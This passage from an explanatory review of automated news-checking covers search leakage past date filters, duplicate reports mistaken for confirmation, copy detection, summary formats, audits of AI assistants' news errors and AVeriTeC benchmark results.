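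Researchers tried to close this gap in later test collections. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild*, let their program search only documents available before someone made the claim. AVeriTeC has the same rule and bars the original fact-check as evidence. It also tests whether the evidence is sufficient by requiring a second person, who has not seen the fact-check, to reach the same verdict from the evidence alone. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* removed results from more than 150 fact-checking sites and added a date filter to each search.

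However, search engines' date filters can let through information from after the cut-off date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions whose answers had since become known, retrieving about 100 pages for each. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cut-off date, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some pages had old publication dates but newer contents, such as a 2016 article with a box of related stories that mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.

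Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how much such hindsight helps by recovering publication dates for AVeriTeC's evidence. A language model judged 84.4% of 2,513 claims correctly with all the evidence and 78.2% with only the evidence that could be dated to before the claim. Much of the gap arose because 54% of the claims had no such earlier evidence. For the remaining claims the gap was 3.1 points. They found no meaningful gap in the numerical collection, where only about 4% of the evidence had a later publication date. That is reassuring, though some pages may have been updated after their publication dates.

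Language models can also have learned during training how a story ended. Without any evidence, the same model labelled 42% of AVeriTeC's true claims as true. When Lu and Setiawan replaced the names in the claims with placeholders, that fell to 13%. An older model, trained before nearly all the events, showed no such drop. The problem grows with newer models. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), a contest for checking claims with pictures, only 22 test claims came after the training cut-off of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

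A program can't use memory or later evidence to check a story that broke this morning, so its score on old claims tends to overstate how well it will do on breaking news.

### Three reports, or one report three times

The opposite mistake is to treat several reports as several confirmations when they all come from one place. Suppose that a story is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1, and that a report from a competent outlet is three times likelier to appear if the story is true. The reader multiplies the odds by three for each report:

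$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid r_1,r_2,r_3)}{P(\text{false}\mid r_1,r_2,r_3)}=1\times 3\times 3\times 3=27$$

Multiplying the odds to reach 27 to 1, a probability of 96%, is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that each outlet would have found out for itself if the story was false. If three websites automatically reprint one news agency article, the second and third copies would appear whether or not the agency was right, so they leave the odds at 3 to 1, or 75%. If the websites' editors make a few checks before printing, the second and third copies might each multiply the odds by, say, 1.2, which would bring them to 4.3 to 1.

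Automatic reprinting is common. Cagé and colleagues report that some French outlets post agency articles without anyone handling them. When an agency broke a story, a second outlet had it within 11 minutes in half of cases and within one second in 5%. Among articles on events that several outlets covered, only 32.6% of the text was original, and more than half of the articles were less than 20% original. These originality figures count only word-for-word copying, so they give a minimum for how much was copied.

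*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) looked for near-copies in a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles, published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. It linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since the sample will often include an article but not its copy. Agency stories accounted for about as many of the copies as shared ownership and syndication (the sale of articles to other outlets) combined.

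In the four experiments reported in *The Illusion of Consensus*, people were as confident in a conclusion when several reports had taken it from one primary source as when it rested on independent sources. In follow-up experiments, which the University of New South Wales described in *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), this illusion weakened when the researchers made it clear that the independent sources had used different methods. A system that lists five links without showing that they share a source is therefore likely to make readers too confident.

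### How programs detect copies

The usual method compares short runs of words. Take the sentence "The mayor resigned on Monday after an audit". It contains six runs of three words, from "the mayor resigned" to "after an audit". A shortened copy, "The mayor resigned on Monday", contains three, all of which are in the original. The Jaccard similarity is the number of runs that the two texts share divided by the number of different runs in both together:

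$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{3}{6}=0.5$$

A score of 0.5 looks like a partial match, even though every word of the shorter text is copied. Dividing the number of shared runs by the number of runs in the shorter text gives 1, which is a better guide when outlets cut articles to fit, as they often do. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how agency stories in the United States historically passed through agency staff, then sometimes a local bureau, then a newspaper that trimmed them for space, and could be edited at each stage.

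Cagé and colleagues detected copying by comparing runs of five words. Their program turned each run into a short code (hashing) to search thousands of articles quickly for matches. It counted a passage as copied only if the match was at least 100 characters long, which excludes stock phrases. For each article, it then calculated the share of text that had not appeared in any earlier article about the event. A news-checking system could show that share beside each link.

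This method fails when a sentence is reworded. For example, "On Monday the mayor quit following an audit" shares no three-word run with the original sentence. Sentence embeddings can catch such cases. *Rewrite the News* (2026) used sentence similarity to trace what the Slovenian Press Agency had taken from foreign agencies. It discarded matches in which the Slovenian article came first and treated the earliest foreign article as the likely source. Reused sentences were most common in the middle of articles, and the openings were the most original part. A program that compares only headlines and first paragraphs would therefore miss much of the borrowing.

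Similar meaning is weaker evidence of copying than identical wording, since two reporters at the same press conference will write similar sentences. Simple word matching has the same problem. *Counting Protests in News Articles* (2021) found that separate articles on one topic share enough text that a program sorting them by similarity places them side by side.

If those two reporters worked separately but both relied on one police statement, their articles are independent evidence that the police made the statement, but not that it is true. Cagé and colleagues judged that 84.5% of the events in their data began with information already in the public domain, such as announcements by governments, police or companies, or with scheduled events such as matches. To detect a shared source, a program has to identify whom each article quotes or credits. A language model can do that when the article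 names its source, but journalists often don't. Leaving aside agency copy, only 3.4% of articles in the French data credited the rival outlet they had copied.

Publication times help to identify the original report, but many pages lack them. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) studied the pages that an AI search service used for coverage of the United States and Iran. Only 33.3% of the pages from premium publishers and 58.4% of the others gave an exact publication time. Ownership records can also help, since *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) found that websites with the same owner are much more alike in what they cover than those with different owners.

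### What the system can truthfully tell the reader

In the first minutes of a story, the useful facts are its age and which places were searched. A system can display that the article appeared 40 minutes ago, that none of six named outlets has reported the story, and that it will search again in an hour. In the French data, half the stories reached a second outlet within 22 minutes, but the average was 169 minutes because some took far longer. Those figures cover only stories that grew to more than ten articles, so they don't show how long to wait for a minor one.

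The wording should also distinguish between finding no reports and finding evidence that doesn't settle the claim. *DEFAME* (2024) describes an automatic fact-checker that looked for reports of an accident in August 2020 involving a fishing net and power lines. It found nothing and concluded that the claim could not be confirmed or refuted, which the test counted as wrong. But it had no evidence to judge. A statement that its two searches had found no reports would have been accurate whether or not the claim was true.

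Exclusives need different treatment because later reports may all depend on one outlet. On 21 October 2013, when *Le Monde* revealed spying by the US National Security Agency, an immediate search would have found no other reports, and a later one would have found many articles that depended on *Le Monde*. Original reporting of this kind was the source of 7% of the events in the French data, and in-depth investigations were the source of 1.3%. These stories are often the most important, and a "potentially fake" message would discredit them when they are new. A system can instead name the outlet that published first, identify later reports that only repeat it, and highlight any that add a document, a witness or a response from the accused.

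A lack of other reports is normal for local news, and may be becoming more so where newspapers merge. *Who Owns the Online Media?* cites a study of 108 Swedish newspapers by Garz and Ots, who found that papers cut their local news after a takeover and shared more articles with their new owner's other titles. A system could test its search on each newspaper's past stories. If only 20 of the last 100 had a match elsewhere, it can show the reader that figure, so the reader knows that an empty result means little. Many matches for a local story are a reason for caution, since genuine local outlets rarely copy one another. *NELA-PS* (2024) found that "pink slime" sites, which imitate local newspapers, had copied 36,063 articles from genuine local outlets and 12,447 from the Associated Press.

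When a story is reported mainly in a small language, a system may find few reports because it is searching in the wrong place. One AVeriTeC claim was that the Indian government had announced an internet shutdown to prevent panic about coronavirus. The labeller found no announcement, but the government's usual channels did not publish in English, so the right label was "not enough evidence". A system that searches only in English should show readers that limit. A better one would also search in the language spoken where the event happened. If it then finds a local report and an English one, it still has to check whether one is a translation of the other.

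## How are the reports summarised, and how often is the summary wrong?

The summary can be wrong even when every related report the search finds is accurate. If a report is false, a faithful summary will repeat the falsehood.

### Four forms of summary

The simplest summary is a set of sentences copied from the reports. Rawat and Kanojia (2021), in *Automated Evidence Collection for Fake News Detection*, gathered evidence this way for social media posts about COVID-19. Their program searches Google for the post and keeps up to three pages with a similarity score above 0.7. From each page it copies the sentences most similar to the post, using a lower cut-off of 0.5 because much stricter cut-offs left some posts with no evidence.

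Copying sentences from reports avoids misquotation but removes their context. For example, "The mayor has resigned" might have followed the words "A hoax email read". Choosing sentences by their similarity to the claim also favours those that repeat it. For a post stating that there was no evidence of children dying because of a COVID-19 vaccine, the program collected four sentences, one of which matched the post's opening word for word.

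Writing a new summary can remove such repetition. Rawat and Kanojia gave the copied sentences to T5, a language model from Google. Its first summary of the vaccine evidence left out that a finding came from PolitiFact, and it broke off at "a trial COVID-19", losing the word "vaccination". After the researchers trained T5 further on FEVER, a collection of claims paired with Wikipedia evidence, its summary included both details.

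They then tested whether the summaries helped a classifier separate real posts from fake ones. On 2,140 test posts, their best classifier scored 98.92 out of 100 without evidence, 99.10 with the first kind of summary and 99.25 with the improved kind, which amounts to roughly 23, 19 and 16 mistakes. A much simpler classifier improved more, from about 100 mistakes to 64 with the improved summaries.

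Some of that gain may come from leaked evidence, such as the sentence reporting PolitiFact's finding. The best classifier already did well without help, and Rawat and Kanojia acknowledge that this collection of posts left almost no room for improvement. They did not measure how often the summaries misstated the pages.

Current systems usually skip the copying step. They give the language model all the reports and instruct it to link each statement to its source. The summary can put events in order and combine details from several outlets, but it loses the reports' exact wording and can include statements that appear in none of them. A linked page may not support the statement it is cited for.

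A third form of summary is a list of questions with short answers, which researchers have also tested on readers. For a story about a resignation, the questions might be "Who announced it?" and "Has the mayor commented?" Each answer can come from one named report, and readers can see when a question has no answer, whereas a paragraph would just omit the point. The weakness is that the summary leaves out any fact the chosen questions don't cover.

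A system can also write a separate account of each side. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a program that turns Reddit discussions into news articles. For each topic, OpenAI's GPT-4o lists reasons to agree and reasons to disagree. The program summarises each list, then writes a third summary that merges the two. On Grammarly's writing score, the "agree" summaries averaged 90.2 and the "disagree" summaries 93.5. The merged summaries averaged 85.7, slightly below the 88.1 for the two summaries placed one after the other. These differences are small for the size of the test, and a writing score does not measure accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues note that no established test exists for summaries of this kind.

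Their method would be risky for checking news because they instruct GPT-4o to give reasons on both sides, so it may produce a case against a claim that nobody disputes. A news-checking system should build each side only from the stances of the reports it has found, and leave a side empty if no report takes it.

### The same reports in two forms

Suppose a reader submits the headline "Mayor resigns over missing money" and the search finds three reports, invented here for illustration:

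- Local paper, Monday morning: two councillors say that Mayor Holt has resigned. Auditors cannot account for €400,000.
- Radio station, Monday afternoon: a spokesman for Holt denies the resignation. The money went on road repairs, according to the spokesman, and clerks recorded it wrongly.
- News agency, Tuesday: the council announces that Holt will step down on 30 June. It gives no reason, and the audit continues.

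A newly written text might run as follows, with each outlet's name as a link:

> Mayor Holt will step down on 30 June, according to the news agency. The council gave no reason. On Monday two councillors had told the local paper that Holt had already resigned, but a spokesman denied this to the radio station. An audit of €400,000 in spending continues.

Separate accounts of each side would look like this:

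| Supports the headline | Disputes the headline |
|---|---|
| Two councillors told the local paper on Monday that Holt had resigned, and auditors cannot account for €400,000. The news agency reports that Holt will step down on 30 June. | A spokesman told the radio station on Monday that Holt had not resigned, and that the money went on road repairs which clerks recorded wrongly. The news agency reports that the council gave no reason for the departure. |

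The written text gives the events in order, which shows that Monday's denial and Tuesday's announcement can both be true. But it leaves out the road repairs, the only explanation Holt's side has offered for the money. The table includes that explanation but presents the denial and the announcement as if they still conflicted, so a hurried reader might think the story is evenly split.

A worse summary would be "Mayor Holt resigned after €400,000 went missing." It describes a future departure as past, treats an unfinished audit as a finding, omits the denial, and implies a cause the council never gave. Even so, it is short and fluent, and at first seems to fit all three reports.

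### Common errors

The largest collection of real examples is in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 EBU members asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, then checked the answers against the sources.

Some answers named the wrong person. In an answer about a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States, ChatGPT said President Zelensky had called the deal "balanced and fair". The cited article correctly attributed those words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister.

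Other summaries contained invented or altered quotations. Perplexity's account of a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, England, included three wrong quotations. Two, attributed to a trade union and the city council, appeared in none of the cited articles. The third changed "savage pay cuts" in a real statement to "drastic pay reductions". The general meaning was the same, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect that the wording had changed.

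Outdated facts were among the most common problems. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini still named him as the current pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Copilot also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Fast-moving stories led assistants to make a related error, combining articles from different days into one account.

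Many citations did not support the sentence they followed. Perplexity cited a report from the German news programme Tagesschau for a description of Viktor Orbán's rule in Hungary as "authoritarian and illiberal", but the report did not contain that description. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all gave some links to pages that had never existed. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called such references "ceremonial citations" because they make an answer look well researched without backing it up.

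A summary can also hide a disagreement. Copilot answered a question about Chinese exports using an article about a radio debate between two people with opposing views, but it gave only one side. This kind of error is hard to notice because every sentence in the answer may be accurate.

The last type of error is presenting an allegation or claim as fact. Asked how President Trump had calculated US import tariffs, Copilot answered that they matched the tariffs that other countries charged. That was the White House's explanation, and several economists had refuted it. A Gemini answer made the opposite error, treating reporting as opinion, when it listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics. SVT had only reported the criticism.

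Leaving out a number can mislead readers as much as getting one wrong. According to a ChatGPT answer, climate change intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which is 11%. The source listed 219 events, but only 29 had enough information to be studied, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%.

Two further errors matter especially to readers checking whether a story is true. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded from this that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Gemini, asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, answered that none had been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

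### How often public assistants get the news wrong

For the study's main results, each broadcaster asked the same 30 questions, which the project team had drawn from real audience questions. Broadcasters translated the questions where necessary, covering 14 languages in all. They used the free versions of the four assistants in late May and early June 2025 and collected 2,709 usable answers. The journalists rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added opinion, and context, recording no issues, some issues or significant issues on each criterion.

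The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant issue (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
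| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

All four assistants were about equally accurate, with significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers. Gemini did far worse overall because 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. Many also credited a broadcaster with information that nobody could trace to it. The test may have encouraged this by starting each question with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. Ordinary users rarely make such a request, so Gemini may have fewer sourcing problems in everyday use.

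The 45% does not mean that 45% of the information was wrong. An answer counts as faulty if one thing in it is seriously wrong, so longer answers have more chances to fail. If each statement in a ten-statement answer had a 5% chance of a significant error, independently of the others, 40% of answers would contain at least one:

$$1-0.95^{10}=0.40$$

The error rate also depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. People are more likely to need help with stories like the earthquake.

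The overall rate also varied from 26% to 67% between broadcasters. Differences between languages may explain some of this, as may stricter judges at some broadcasters, although the project team tried to make the ratings consistent. The judges worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, and the EBU wants publishers to have more control over that use. The judges' examples are specific enough for others to check, but a neutral panel might have separated minor from significant issues differently.

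The BBC had run a similar test with answers from December 2024. It found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers in that round and 37% of 237 in the second. Gemini's accuracy improved most. Significant accuracy issues fell from 46% to 25% of its answers, but its sourcing stayed about as poor. ChatGPT's accuracy did not improve, though it ran on GPT-4o both times. The comparison is rough because the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second.

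The assistants also refused fewer questions, 0.5% in the second study compared with 3% in the BBC's first. An assistant should decline to answer when the reports do not settle a matter, so a lower refusal rate is an improvement only if the extra answers are sound.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested a narrower skill, identifying news articles from excerpts (Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*). Its researchers gave excerpts to eight AI search tools and asked for each article's headline, publisher and other details. They ran 1,600 queries (Government Technology, *How often do AI search engines cite incorrect sources?*). The tools answered more than 60% of them incorrectly and rarely indicated uncertainty (Fortune, 2025). Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3 (eWeek).

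This test involved no summarising, so its 60% figure is little evidence of whether an answer gets the news right. It is relevant to news-checking systems because they need to trace a passage back to the article it came from. A tool that names the wrong publisher will send the reader to the wrong place, and may credit a reputable outlet with a story it never ran.

Both audits are old by the standards of these products. The EBU still quoted the 45% figure in July 2026 when it called for rules on AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). More recent tests, which used other methods, suggest that assistants have improved but still have trouble with time.

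Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. However, some chatbots presented outdated policies and figures as current, and others gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all four nations. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots also did fairly well in an August 2026 test on foreign propaganda, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

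AI assistants still had difficulty with breaking news at the start of 2026. When the United States captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, *Wired* asked several assistants about it. Some answers were badly wrong, including one that flatly denied the capture had happened. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) used the case to argue that platforms should be held accountable for misreporting such events.

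### Answers written from search snippets

The habit Zhang and colleagues noticed, of searching without opening the pages found, can produce outdated answers. In August 2026, Walters, Chen and Toni (*Retrieved but Not Read*, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

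To measure how common this is, Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. The facts covered drug labels, company finances, athletes' transfers, deaths, senior executives and the classification of chemicals. Each had an old value, which a model might reproduce from its training, and a current one, which it could find only by searching. The researchers asked about the facts in several ways, from open questions to requests to check a statement.

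In a first test with OpenAI's own search service, Luna searched every time but answered 53.6% of queries from snippets alone. A second test compared Luna with six configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download, under identical conditions on 223 of the facts. Each received the same ten search results for a fact, always including a page with the current value. The share of queries answered without opening any page ranged from 2.6% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Luna's share fell to 9.9%, so its reliance on snippets depended partly on the search software around it.

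Searching raised accuracy on statement checks by 27 to 42 percentage points. With search, the models answered 86% to 95% of open questions correctly, excluding those they declined to answer. But across the seven configurations, 6.4% of answers written from snippets alone were outdated, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. Citations contradicted the answer in 6.4% and 2.3% of cases, respectively.

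The gap was largest in sport. Among the open-weight models, 20.2% of the snippet-only answers about athletes' clubs were outdated, against 2.1% of answers that cited a page the model had opened, although the second figure rests on only 48 answers. The search results help to explain this, because a model that read only snippets often had to choose between an athlete's old and new clubs. At least one snippet named the new club for 72% of the athletes, and at least one named the old club for 70%.

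These comparisons do not prove that opening a page prevents errors. Part of the gap may reflect weaker models, since those that skipped pages most often included Qwen3 8B, a small model that made more mistakes of most kinds. A further experiment gives better evidence because it compares each model with itself. Walters and colleagues asked three models about 50 athletes who had changed clubs, checking whether the models would judge a statement naming the old club to be accurate. The table shows how often the models wrongly accepted the statement. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

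| What the model received | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Ten search results, with the option to open pages | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The athlete's current Wikipedia page | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Supplying the page removed nearly all the errors for Gemma and gpt-oss, and half of them for Qwen. Gemma had not opened a page in any of its 14 failures. Surprisingly, Qwen accepted the outdated statement only once without evidence but 16 times with search results (top row). One likely reason is that snippets naming the old club appeared to confirm the statement.

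A news-checking system could therefore open the main reports itself and give their text to the language model, rather than letting the model decide whether to read them. That takes longer and costs more, and it does not solve everything, because Qwen still gave wrong answers when it had the right page. To find out why, Walters and colleagues examined the model's internal calculations layer by layer. They gave it a fact sheet naming a player's old club, together with the player's current Wikipedia page, and asked for the current club. When it answered wrongly, the current club was ahead partway through the later layers, but the old club overtook it just before the answer, so the page had influenced the model but not enough to outweigh the old information.

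The old club in that experiment appeared in both the fact sheet and the model's training data. Similarly, a reader who submits an inaccurate article puts the false statement in front of the model alongside the evidence against it. In a related test, the researchers asked models to supply sources for a list of facts that included one outdated line. Luna failed to flag the outdated line in 10 of 81 cases and gpt-oss-120b in 29 of 44. Repeating the full request after each opened page corrected about a quarter of the failures on these lists.

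On open questions that asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for up-to-date answers. A reader who clicked the link in an outdated answer would usually have discovered the mistake, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

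Luna was the only commercial model in the study, and larger or newer models may open pages more often. Luna's error rate could be higher in ordinary conversation, because most of the prompts required a fixed form of answer, which made it less likely to accept false statements in a separate check without search. The results aren't directly comparable with the 31% rate of sourcing problems in the EBU and BBC study, because the journalists counted missing and irrelevant sources, while Walters and colleagues counted only citations that contradicted the answer.

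### Checking the summary before the reader sees it

Since few readers follow the links, a second program could check the summary against its sources before they read it. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, tested a program that splits a summary into at most ten claims. For each claim, it gathers the first 2,000 characters of the original article, the opening sections of three Wikipedia articles and five snippets from the search engine DuckDuckGo.

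Two language models from different companies, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, then score how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 (full support) to 1 (full contradiction). The program averages the two scores:

$$s=\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{2}$$

If *s* is above 0.5, a third model, Qwen-Plus, rewrites that claim and changes as little else as possible. The program repeats the process up to three times and takes about a minute per summary.

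Xie and Ni tested the program on 100 news summaries, of which 43 were accurate and 57 contained one altered detail, such as a wrong name, date or number. The average factuality score rose from 81 to 82 out of 100. The accurate summaries stayed at 99, so the program did not make them worse. The altered summaries rose only from 67 to 69, which means most of the planted errors remained.

The averaging rule probably explains part of this. If one model gives a claim a score of 1, meaning certainly false, and the other gives it 0, the average is exactly 0.5 and the program doesn't change the claim. A lower threshold would catch more errors but would also change more correct sentences. The program could also miss evidence because it cuts the article off after 2,000 characters. When Xie and Ni replaced Qwen-Plus with a Llama model from Meta, the program made no corrections in the 100 summaries.

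The paper presents its results more favourably by comparing its score of 82 with the much lower 60 of an earlier correction method that used one search engine. That 60 comes from another team's paper, and the two sets of scores are probably not comparable because the summaries in this test scored 81 before any correction. Qwen-Plus also gave the factuality scores, so it was scoring its own corrections.

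Three trained evaluators rated 50 summaries before and after the process, and the average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. A rise that large is hard to explain if the program changed only a small fraction of the summaries. If it had changed one in ten, those summaries would have had to gain an average of 3.6 points, when the most a summary could gain is 4.

Xie and Ni's program rewrites a flagged sentence, so the reader never learns that the evidence conflicted. A news-checking system that leaves the judgement to readers could instead mark the sentence and show the contradicting passage beside it. It could then use a lower threshold for flagging, because a false alarm would take the reader only a few seconds to check and would leave the correct sentence intact.

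## How accurate are these systems on real claims, and where do errors arise?

Most published accuracy figures are for automatic fact-checkers, because their verdicts are easy to score. Researchers run the program on claims that professionals have already checked and see whether the labels match. A news-checking system produces no label to compare, so people have to read the sources to score its summary, as the journalists in the EBU and BBC audit did. Researchers also have to run an experiment on readers to learn whether the summary helps them.

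Scores for automatic fact-checkers give some indication of how well news-checking systems work, because both search for reports and need to establish what each report says about a claim. Both will fail if the search misses the decisive report. But when a fact-checker reaches the wrong verdict from good evidence, a reader who saw the same evidence might have judged correctly. Tests that score the evidence separately from the verdict are therefore the most informative here, though they don't measure whether a summary is faithful or clear.

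### The AVeriTeC benchmark

AVeriTeC pairs each of its fact-checked claims with evidence, written as questions and answers from web pages, and with one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last verdict covers claims that hold only for a selection of the facts. One example is the US politician Morgan Griffith's 2020 claim that the country had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

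For the 2025 round of the contest on this benchmark, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues collected 1,000 new claims, all from 2024 (*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, 2025). They discarded any claim on which annotators still disagreed after a second attempt, so the test has fewer ambiguous claims than ordinary news. Of the remaining claims, 71.9% were refuted, 22.2% supported, 4.2% lacked evidence and 1.7% had conflicting evidence. A program that always answered "refuted" would therefore get 71.9% of the verdicts right without searching for anything.

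The AVeriTeC score prevents this by counting a verdict only if the evidence behind it is good enough. A language model splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and checks how many of them appear in the program's evidence. That share is called recall. The score over *N* claims is

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{verdict}_i\text{ correct}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{recall}_i>0.5]$$

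where each **1** equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the annotators' evidence for a claim contains four facts. A program with the right verdict and three of the facts earns the point, while a program with the right verdict and two of them earns nothing. Only the first ten pieces of evidence count, and there is no penalty for irrelevant ones, although a reader would have to wade through them.

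A claim can be checked with evidence other than what the annotators used. To compare drinking in South Africa with that in other countries, a program could find that it ranked ninth of 53 African countries, or that the average person drank 7.1 litres. Either might be enough, but a program that finds one when the annotators used the other may get no credit. The score therefore understates how often the program's evidence would satisfy a reader.

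### Results from 2025

The organisers allowed only open-weight models running on one graphics card with 23 GB of memory, and programs had to average no more than a minute per claim. Programs did not search the live web, because the organisers supplied about 1,000 web addresses for each claim, of which 593 on average yielded readable text. This collection always included the pages the annotators had used, and the organisers had built some of the search queries behind it from the annotators' questions and answers.

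That made retrieval much easier than it would be for a new story. On 20 sample claims, Akhtar and colleagues found complete evidence for 6 by searching Google for the claim alone, and for 19 with all the queries they used to build the collection.

The table gives each program's official score, average recall, time per claim and the score it would have received under the previous year's rules, as reported in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025).

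| Program | 2025 score | Evidence recall | Seconds per claim | Score under old rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | 33.2% | 47.7% | 54 | 41% |
| HUMANE | 27.1% | 43.0% | 29 | 45% |
| Yellow Flash | 25.3% | 41.0% | 32 | 16% |
| FZIGOT | 24.4% | 40.0% | 19 | 46% |
| EFC | 20.5% | 35.2% | 7 | 49% |
| Checkmate | 20.4% | 33.7% | 23 | 38% |
| Organisers' baseline | 20.2% | 33.6% | 34 | 50% |
| OldJoe | 15.2% | 38.8% | 49 | not reported |

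The 2024 contest allowed large commercial models and compared evidence by shared words. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported a winning score of 63% among 21 entries. That score is not directly comparable with the one about half as high a year later, because the rules changed. Under the old rules, the organisers' baseline would have come first in the later contest. When people rated the evidence in 2024, their ratings had almost no correlation with the old score. The new score had a correlation of about 0.4 with human ratings of coverage, which is better but still modest.

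The winning program selected ten passages with their surrounding text, around 60,000 characters in all, and gave them to Qwen3 14B, which wrote the questions, answers and verdict in a single step. Ullrich and Drchal credit its success mainly to the amount of text the model received. The organisers' baseline worked with single sentences.

Accuracy looks much better without the evidence requirement. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reported that the second-placed program got 69.2% of verdicts right on the benchmark's 500 development claims, which teams use for tuning. Among the programs compared in *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025), the paper's own system did best on those claims, at 76.4%. It was built around a model with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The system searched the live web and limited results to pages from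 before the claim, though some later pages may still have got through the date filter.

A program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 61% on the same claims. Three models that received no evidence did worse, scoring 47% to 53%. By searching for and reading evidence, ClaimCheck scored about 15 points higher than the program that always answered "refuted".

### Claims that the evidence does not settle

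No program in the 2025 contest scored above 10% on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". The winner got about 4 of 42 claims right (10%) in the first group and 1 of 17 (6%) in the second. Some teams had removed these labels from their programs' options. That was a sensible way to raise the total score, since the labels are rare and hard to get right. It would be a bad design for a product, though, because many new stories are unsettled when readers first want to check them.

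The organisers also asked members of the competing teams to assess samples of evidence that other programs had retrieved. When these people found the evidence insufficient for a verdict, the programs had still answered "supported" or "refuted" in 70% of cases. The programs agreed with them much more often when the evidence was clear, in 77% of cases where people thought it refuted the claim and 80% where they thought it supported the claim.

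People rated almost 80% of the evidence as mostly or very relevant to the claim, but in 41% of samples the evidence covered little or none of what the annotators had used. A reader could easily mistake such a list for the result of a thorough search, because most of it is relevant.

Performance also varied with the kind of claim. The winner scored 49% on claims about whether someone had said the words attributed to them, 40% on claims about events and properties, and only 17% on claims with numbers. To check a numerical claim, the program often has to find the right year, place and definition and then do a calculation, so evidence that is only nearly relevant is of little use.

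### Stronger models and claims with pictures

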